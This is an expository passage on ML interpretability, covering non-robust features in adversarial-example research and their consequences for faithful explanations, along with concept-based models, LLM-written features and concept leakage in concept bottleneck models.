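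6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The labels in step 5 look arbitrary to a person, so there seems to be nothing to learn. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet photographs of animals in nine broad groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
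|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every photograph of a given class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "frog". This test is stricter than the one with random labels, where altering a picture of a dog labelled "ship" may add a faint but recognisable trace of a ship that the classifier can learn from. A later analysis by Goh found a small amount of such leakage. With fixed wrong labels, a classifier that had learned from what people can see would call every dog in the test a frog and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

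Later experiments have reproduced the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five kinds of medical images. Their new classifiers scored 59% on tissue slides (11% by guessing) and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (50% by guessing).

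In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. They started with a classifier produced by adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each photograph and trains the classifier on the result. They assumed that this classifier's final layer of learned features recorded only robust patterns. For each training photograph, they changed an unrelated photograph until its features in that layer matched those of the training photograph, and gave it the training photograph's label. They then trained a new classifier on these changed photographs in the ordinary way.

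| CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary photographs | Small adversarial changes | Larger adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust features only, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The second row suggests that classifiers are easy to fool partly because of the data they learn from. This claim has held up less well than the rest of the argument. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different limit on the changes, the classifier trained on robust features scored 42.2% against small changes but only 2.0% against larger ones, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained classifier. They found that the classifier trained on robust features had gone back to using non-robust ones, so the rebuilt pictures must still have contained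 some.

### What this means for explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves" as long as models rely on non-robust features. A method that favours clean, recognisable pictures may produce them by hiding patterns that the model used.

The classifier trained on random labels is the clearest case. Suppose it correctly recognises a cat in an ordinary photograph, and an explanation attributes the prediction to the ears and whiskers. Ears and whiskers were about equally common under every label in the training set, so the classifier can't have learned much about cats from them. Most viewers would still find the explanation convincing.

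Non-robust features alone are enough to reach 63.3% accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original classifier's 95.3% accuracy comes from them. An ordinary classifier can use ears and whiskers as well as these faint patterns.

### How strange are these patterns?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are closely tied to things people recognise. A classifier may respond to a tiny detail of a cat's whiskers that would mean nothing on its own. Springer and colleagues contrast such entangled features with dataset artefacts unrelated to the cat.

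To test this, they took classifiers trained only on relabelled photographs and showed them pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. A classifier that had learned only unrelated artefacts should have scored no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the classifier trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, and the one trained with fixed wrong labels scored 11% to 14%. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, where guessing would score 11%, the scores were 24% to 31% and 22% to 24%, respectively.

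This is evidence of some entanglement, but not much. The first of these classifiers scored 46.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so much of what it had learned did not help it classify the rebuilt ones. Part of its success may also have come from non-robust features left in the rebuilt pictures, if Crawford and colleagues are right about them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern should be called useful only if it helps with more than one kind of training. They trained networks in four ways on pictures rebuilt to contain only non-robust features. One way used labels, and the other three had the network fill in hidden patches, remove noise, or match altered copies of the same picture. They then added a simple classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary pictures.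 For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. This makes the features less informative about the objects being classified, such as cats. But an explanation of a classifier trained with labels still has to describe the features that classifier uses, whether or not they would be useful to another network.

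Crawford and colleagues point out that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also affected the copies. An alteration that didn't had probably exploited a blind spot of that one network, which they call an adversarial bug. When each brightness value could change by at most 1/255, about 64% of the successful alterations hardly affected the copies. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations designed not to affect the copies, the new classifier scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing. Fooling a classifier therefore doesn't prove that it relies on hidden but predictive patterns. The original relabelling experiment is much better evidence, because random blind spots would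 not have helped a new classifier recognise ordinary photographs.

A rival explanation of adversarial examples does not require patterns that people cannot perceive. Networks can store more learned internal features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that an adversary slightly changes many unrelated features at once, and that the small side effects add up to a wrong answer. The alteration looks like noise to people, although every feature involved may be sensible. On this view, a classifier can learn from the relabelled photographs because they contain jumbled combinations of useful features.

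In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features made a network easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. That result also fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that stops using faint patterns has fewer features to store. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they present this as an addition to existing explanations. If superposition is the main cause, there is more hope of describing in human terms what the network uses, though researchers would first have to separate the overlapping features.

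People may have some sensitivity to these alterations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that the alterations affect human judgements too. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, including images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement dropped to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Even a real effect of this kind would not make an explanation understandable, because people can favour an answer without knowing what they are responding to.

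### Artefacts or real properties

Buckner asks whether a predictive pattern that people can't recognise is a real property of the world. The pattern helps with new photographs, so it isn't random noise, but it could be an artefact. Buckner's example is lens flare. A flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light source is, but its shape depends largely on the lens, and the flare isn't part of the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When an analyst approximates a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

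Other patterns may be real but invisible to people. Many birds have a type of colour-detecting cell that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to us may show striking contrasts to another bird. Those contrasts help to explain the mating display, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them just because people can't see them.

Buckner connects the question to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain future date or blue after it. Goodman asked why we should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful for prediction. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust the properties we notice, but not to reject the ones we don't. Our ancestors never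 needed to predict how proteins fold, so evolution would not have shaped us to notice the properties useful for that task.

Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers can classify these patterns and find out which design choices produce them. They can check whether a pattern turns up with very different methods. They can also test whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. For example, if scientists could use a pattern to produce a particular protein fold, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

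Li and colleagues' results come close to the second test, and they count against many non-robust features, which lost most of their usefulness under other kinds of training. The retinal pattern looks more like a real property. It helped with photographs from an outside clinic, and it would not be surprising if male and female eyes differed. The signal for race is harder to judge. The workshop summary suggests that it may reflect differences in general health or disease severity, in which case it would be real but provide little information about race itself.

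Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. A lens flare spoils a survey photograph, but a film director may add one deliberately. Whether a feature is an artefact matters less to someone explaining a prediction than to a scientist, because a faithful explanation has to include whatever the model used.

### Faithful or understandable

If an explanation can be no easier to understand than the features it describes, a complete explanation of a model that uses non-robust features will be partly incomprehensible. If a developer leaves that part out, a viewer can't tell how much is missing.

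A readable explanation can still be accurate when a model uses such patterns. When LIME covers a cat's head, it removes the whiskers along with any faint pattern in the same place, so a high weight for the head may be accurate even if the model didn't rely on the whiskers.

The problem also arises when nobody is attacking the model. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that faint patterns had misled the ordinary network on that 4.3%. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of those photographs right.

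They had selected those photographs because the network got them wrong, so any change to them could only raise its score from zero. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the photographs from the group and brought others in, as one would expect if many were borderline cases. Still, an auditor who wants to know why a network misclassified an ordinary photograph should allow for a cause that people cannot see. An easy first test is to filter out fine detail and check whether the prediction changes.

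Imperceptible patterns are much less of a problem in tables with a few dozen named columns. An explanation can list every input the model receives, and people can see all of them, even if the model combines them in complicated ways. The invented dog pattern needed thousands of values, each carrying a tiny amount of information. A table with thousands of gene measurements would be more like a photograph in this respect than a loan application.

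### Training a model to use what people can see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the remedy has to come during training, since no explanation method can make a model use different patterns. Adversarial training is the usual choice. A non-robust feature is a liability when the worst small change can reverse it, so the network learns to rely on it less. In most cases this makes the network less accurate on ordinary images:

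| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 70.4% |
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |

The ImageNet figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the medical ones from Mouton and colleagues. The loss of accuracy depends on how large a change the network has to withstand. When the limit on that change is three times as high, accuracy on ImageNet falls to 62.8%. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss is not inevitable for every task.

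In a hospital, accuracy on flawed images matters too. When Mouton and colleagues added noise, blur and other faults, the ordinary network's accuracy on tissue slides fell to 24.9%, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained one. On retinal scans the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. The adversarially trained networks had this advantage on four of the five kinds of images, all except the pneumonia X-rays. However, the researchers had not trained the ordinary networks on faulty images, and doing so might close part of the gap with smaller drawbacks than adversarial training.

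For one scan of a kidney, Mouton and colleagues also compared maps of the pixels that most affected each network's prediction. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and hardly changed after a small alteration. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise, but it is not necessarily a worse explanation, because it may accurately describe a network that relies on noise-like patterns. Mouton and colleagues note that nobody knows whether doctors would give up some accuracy for a model whose explanations they can follow, and suggest asking doctors.

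Adversarial training also discourages a network from using fragile patterns, which are not quite the same as patterns people can't perceive. The signal for race in medical scans survives blurring and noise, so a network might keep using it after such training even though radiologists can't see it. A visible watermark would survive too. Someone still has to work out which patterns the network uses after training and whether they correspond to anything doctors have a name for.

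## Features built from human concepts

Developers can train a model on features that people can already name, instead of looking for names after training. The final calculation then uses "yellow wings" for a photograph, or "well organised" for an article, instead of pixels or word counts. This involves more than choosing the clearest columns in a table, because somebody has to invent the features and decide which value each case gets.

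### Concepts written by experts

The "participation" score that experts devised for online courses is one such feature. Zytek and colleagues report that child-welfare screeners relied on age groups that followed the stages of child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. For a forest dataset, they suggest merging three measurements of shade at different times of day into one "light level".

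The expert's formula determines what such a feature contains. Anyone with access to the formula can check it, but most readers see only the feature's name. Suppose "participation" is the number of hours of video watched plus two points for each homework attempt. A student who watches ten hours of video and attempts no homework scores 10, and so does one who attempts five assignments and watches no video. A teacher would probably want to treat these students differently. According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, a concept such as "neighborhood quality" can hide important information, sometimes "nefariously". A lender could include the ethnic make-up of an area in the formula, and readers who saw only the name would not know.

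### Asking a crowd for reasons

Experts are expensive, and people often can't say which clues they rely on. Cheng and Bernstein (2015), in *Flock*, describe software that gets features from paid crowdworkers by having them compare examples. One task was to distinguish paintings by Claude Monet from those of Alfred Sisley, who had a similar style. The process has five steps:

1. Show workers one painting by each artist, without saying which is which. Ask them to guess, and to write down how the two differ.
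2. Split these explanations into separate reasons and sort the reasons into about 50 groups with similar wording.
3. For each group, have workers write yes/no questions that sum it up, such as whether the painting contains flowers, and vote on the best one.
4. Have three workers answer each question for each painting, and keep the majority answer.
5. Train a model on the answers.

The comparison in the first step matters because workers gave answers like "it makes me laugh" when Cheng and Bernstein asked them directly what makes a joke popular.

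They tried the method on six tasks in which guessing would be right half the time:

| Task | Workers' own verdict | Model with workers' features | Model with workers' and automatic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 63% | 65% |
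| Answer preferred by the person who asked | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | 61% | not tested |

The workers noticed useful features but didn't know how much weight to give them. When ten workers ranked the features for each task by importance, their rankings were almost unrelated to how well the features predicted the outcome. For example, repetition was the best predictor of a joke's popularity, but the workers ranked it last on average.

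A feature's name can be misleading even when people do the labelling. One feature used to identify honest hotel reviews was whether they mentioned things only a guest would know. Few of the workers who labelled the reviews can have stayed at these hotels, so they could judge only whether a detail sounded like inside knowledge. Their answers helped the model, but the feature's name does not quite describe what they judged.

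### Language models as feature writers

Cheng and Bernstein paid about $35 per task for the questions and another $12 to label each feature. Language models can now do both jobs. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, describe a method for data that combine a table with text, such as a book review with its star rating and date. It repeats these steps up to 15 times:

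1. Write a prompt that contains the current model's score, pairs of cases it ranks in the wrong order, some it ranks correctly, the best features so far and the names of those already tried.
2. Have a powerful language model (GPT-5.4) propose about 90 new features. Each definition consists of a name, a short list of possible values and a description.
3. Have a cheaper language model (GPT-4.1-nano) read every text and pick one value for each feature.
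4. Add the features one at a time to a model built from decision trees, always choosing the one that improves predictions most, and stop at ten.
5. Put the new model's mistakes into the next prompt.

One example prompt is a request for a feature that would separate two projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The model gives a 35% chance of success to "Smart Herb Garden", which succeeded, and 62% to "Revolutionary concept changes everything", which failed. One of the resulting features for Kickstarter is how specific the title's main noun is, with values from "highly specific" to "no clear core noun".

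Barlier and Skrlj measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. They also tried replacing the ten features with text embeddings, whose numbers have no readable meaning.

| Dataset and outcome | Table only | With ten written features | With embeddings instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter: project gets funded | 0.7444 | 0.7639 | 0.7572 |
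| Amazon Books: readers find the review helpful | 0.7611 | 0.8366 | 0.8201 |
| Stack Overflow: question is of high quality | 0.8544 | 0.9320 | 0.9510 |

The readable features did better than the embeddings on two datasets and worse on the third. Combining both with word counts gave the best results on all three (0.7692, 0.8510 and 0.9700), so the ten readable features evidently miss some of what the text contains.

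Barlier and Skrlj ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP contributions, and a written feature came first on every dataset. They say that SHAP makes each prediction fully transparent. For one review, SHAP attributes the prediction "helpful" to the reviewer's discussion of the book's ideas (+0.36), a deep inspection of the book (+0.18) and a five-star rating (+0.09).

The SHAP values for the Kickstarter dataset may be unreliable. The specificity of the main noun has an average contribution of 2.25, nearly ten times that of the next feature. This is too large to be a probability, so it is presumably in log-odds, where 2.25 multiplies or divides the odds of success by more than nine. The other contributions are too small to cancel this out. A feature with this much influence should greatly improve the ranking of projects if it is predictive, yet all ten features together raised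 the AUC by only 0.02.

A more general problem is that Barlier and Skrlj report no comparison between the cheaper model's labels and a person's. The chart shows that "deep inspection" raised the prediction, but readers can't tell from it whether the language model gave that label to reviewers who had inspected the book closely or just to those who wrote at length.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a similar loop with a simpler final model. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no features and answers them for each case. A logistic regression then weights the answers to make the prediction. After every round, the language model receives data on which classes the regression confused, how often each feature applied to each class, and how much accuracy fell without that feature. It then replaces the weak features, and the loop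 keeps the new set only if accuracy improves.

| Task | First set of features | Features after 15 rounds | Language model answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (4 classes) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in an online comment (7 classes) | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Each figure is an average over three splits of 500 examples, with 100 test cases in each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the credit result is large enough to take seriously. When the language model answered directly, it classed 81% of applicants as risky, although only half were.

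Some of these features are unambiguous, such as "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which a person or a line of code can check against a credit report. Others can mislead. One emotion feature is "negation followed by positive words indicating sarcasm", but its examples are "not great" and "not nice", and people who say "not great" are usually being sincere. Butler and colleagues suggest that the credit features could support the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, subject to further audits. One of those features is "recent illegal-trade activity", and an applicant who read this in a notice might think the lender was accusing them of a crime. A "trade" in a credit report is a loan or other account, and "illegal" here probably means that payments were late.

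Butler and colleagues report no human evaluation of the labels or the explanations. They do warn that a badly calibrated labeller can corrupt an otherwise transparent model, and that developers need to check the labels separately from the final predictions.

### Concept bottleneck models

The same idea works for images if a neural network does the labelling. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the outcome only from those. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the two parts, which can be written as

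$$\hat c=f(x),\qquad \hat y=g(\hat c)$$

Here *x* is the image, *f* is a neural network that scores each concept, and *g* is usually a linear formula that turns the scores into a prediction. For a standard collection of bird photographs, *f* scores 112 concepts, such as bill shape and body colour, and *g* predicts one of 200 species. To train *f*, developers normally need photographs that people have labelled for every concept.

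The explanation comes from the weights in *g*, which show how much each concept contributed. Users can also correct the model. If *f* fails to detect a bird's yellow wings, a birdwatcher can enter the right value, and *g* recalculates the species. The network *f* itself stays opaque, as Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT*, so a user can see that the model detected yellow wings but not how it detected them.

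That may not matter much as long as the score for "yellow wings" contains only information about yellow wings, but it often contains other information too.

### Concept leakage

Suppose two equally common species both have yellow wings, but only one lives near water. The network scores "yellow wings" at 0.91 for the land bird and 0.97 for the water bird because the background also affects the score. Both scores mean "yes", but if *g* chooses the water bird whenever the score is above 0.94, it will tell the two species apart perfectly, and the explanation will attribute the choice to yellow wings even though both species have them.

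Researchers call this concept leakage. It arises because training rewards any information that improves the final prediction, even if it is carried by a concept it has nothing to do with. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a birdwatcher confirms that the land bird's wings are yellow and changes 0.91 to 1, the model switches to the wrong species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can lower the accuracy of leaky models, because a person enters only the information the concept is supposed to contain.

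One way to measure leakage is to compare how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the outcome:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)$$

*Y* is the outcome, *C<sub>i</sub>* is the true value of concept *i*, and *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for it. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the leakage is one bit, because the score fully identifies the species even though the true wing colour is the same for both. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses leakage measures of this kind, along with a similar measure of how much the concepts reveal about one another. It compares pairs of models that perform about equally well but leak by different amounts, which shows that a developer can't detect leakage from accuracy alone.

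Debole and colleagues tested for leakage in another way. They took the concepts least related to the outcome and trained two simple classifiers to predict it, one on the concepts' true values and the other on the model's scores for them. If the second does better, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. They repeated this with more and more concepts and converted the average performance gap to a scale from 0 to 1.

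The models predicted the gender of celebrities in photographs from 39 other concepts, such as baldness and glasses. The leakage score was 0.41 for a model trained on people's concept labels and ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for four models whose concept labels or scores came from other AI models. All five predicted gender very well, with F1 scores of at least 0.95. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.) On the bird photographs, leakage was 0.10 with people's labels and no more than 0.02 with the others, so automatic labels don't always increase leakage.

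Good predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the intended concepts. In a test with computer-generated shapes, Debole and colleagues had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, label 42 concepts such as colours and shapes. Only about 32% of the concepts it marked as present were there, and it found about 30% of those that were. A bottleneck model trained to reproduce CLIP's scores still detected the target object, a red pill, with an F1 score of 0.96 and a leakage score of 0.64.

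### Tests, remedies and a defence

A simple remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no before *g* receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Both birds then get a 1 for "yellow wings", and *g* can no longer tell them apart. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, for example about a wing that is half hidden. It also doesn't help if the network's mistakes follow a pattern. If the network wrongly answers "yes" to "red feet" for every water bird, *g* can use that error instead.

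*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simple tests for leakage, which occurs when a model predicts outcomes using information other than the concepts. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels no longer match the images, so if the model still predicts the outcome well, it must be getting information some other way. In the second, they replace the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something besides the concepts. A model trained without people's concept labels leaked strongly in these tests, but the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

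However, a low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found concept-to-outcome leakage between 0.05 and 0.11 for three of them and only 0.0017 for the fourth. But the fourth model predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the prediction.

Some researchers think the effort to eliminate leakage is misguided. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to use only the listed concepts can make it much less accurate, which is likely when the list is incomplete. If two species differ only in a stripe that isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck model can't tell them apart. The developer may have to trade accuracy for clarity, as when choosing understandable features for a table.

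The objection is good, but it is stronger for some kinds of leakage than for others. Several designs send extra information to *g* by a separate route, which the paper also counts as a source of leakage. An explanation of such a model could list "other information" with its own contribution, and readers would at least know how much of the prediction the named concepts leave unexplained. If the same information is hidden in the score for "yellow wings", readers will draw a false conclusion about birds.

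### Who checks a sincerity score?

All these leakage tests require the true values of the concepts. People can look at a wing to see whether it is yellow, but language models also score qualities that are much harder to check. Suppose a parole board uses a model with a feature called "sincerity of apology", which a language model scores from each prisoner's letter. The score might mostly reflect the length of the letter or the writer's education. The feature would still be labeled "sincerity" in every explanation, and people would probably rate it as understandable on a questionnaire.

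Studies comparing the scores with people's judgements have so far found widely varying levels of agreement. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), concept labels from a language model agreed with people's labels only 21.8% of the time. A model trained on them was still 68.5% accurate, a drop of 5.8% compared with expert labels, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that the labels are right. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) found much better agreement with experts, with an F1 score of 0.80 for the best language model on features ranging from exclamation marks to metaphors. The paper also warns that labelling errors carry over into later conclusions and may produce more false discoveries.

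In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) made a more careful check of software that marks short exam answers. A language model lists up to 15 statements that appear in students' answers to a question. For each new answer, it labels each statement as fully paraphrased, partially paraphrased or not paraphrased, and a simple formula converts these labels into a mark. A teacher who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the mark.

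Seven people labelled 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas without seeing the software's labels. Their agreement with one another was between 0.67 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then compared three language models with the majority view, using a different measure of agreement with the same end points:

| Labelling model | Science | Reading: information | Reading: literature |
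|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The model that did best in science did worst in literature, so a developer can't check a labeller on one subject and assume it will work on another. The averages also don't show that the fine-tuned model's F1 score for partial paraphrases was only about 0.2 in science and literature. All these figures are less precise than they appear because each subject had only 50 pairs. Kim and colleagues warn that a readable system can create "a false sense of validity" if nobody audits it.

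Some methods infer scores from the reasons a language model gives, which makes the scores harder to check. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a language model picks the better of two items and gives reasons for its choice. A statistical model then estimates each item's score on each feature, assuming that the language model is more likely to cite a feature the more that feature favours the winner. But Kim and colleagues point out that the reasons language models give often don't reflect how they reached an answer. A "clarity" score obtained this way might partly measure how often clarity sounds like a good reason.

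Even perfect agreement with people would not show that a score measures sincerity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, describes a stricter standard. A score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in whatever is being measured and changes in it cause the score to change. A score for paraphrase in an exam answer can meet this standard, because anyone can point to the paraphrased words. But sincerity is an attribute of the prisoner, and the letter being scored is at best evidence of it.

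People are also bad at judging such evidence. Cheng and Bernstein's workers identified lies on video only 53% of the time. A language model that agreed perfectly with judges like these would measure how sincere a letter sounds, so "sounds sincere to readers" would be a more accurate name. To justify the original name, the board would need letters from people whose sincerity it could establish another way, as the hotel-review researchers knew which reviews were fake. An easier test would be to correct the spelling and grammar in some letters without changing what they say. If the scores rise, the feature is measuring something other than sincerity.

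*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) proposes estimating, with statistical guarantees, how uncertain each of a language model's concept labels is, and using these estimates in training. This should limit the damage from doubtful labels. But such guarantees usually depend on a set of cases with trusted labels, which are easy to get for a concept like yellow wings and very hard to get for one like sincerity.

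### Names for learned internal features

The same question arises when researchers name a network's learned internal features, but here the feature exists before its name. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists separately judged 723 candidate features. The language model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138. Both accepted 103, so the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features the language model accepted. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) treats such names as hypotheses that are often hard to validate. It therefore uses the names to label images and trains a new bottleneck on those labels, instead of using the internal features directly. However, a feature can be meaningful even if it doesn't match people's labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found internal features that responded to ships'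 masts and to the blaze on a dog's face, which the standard human annotations had left out or covered only as part of something larger.
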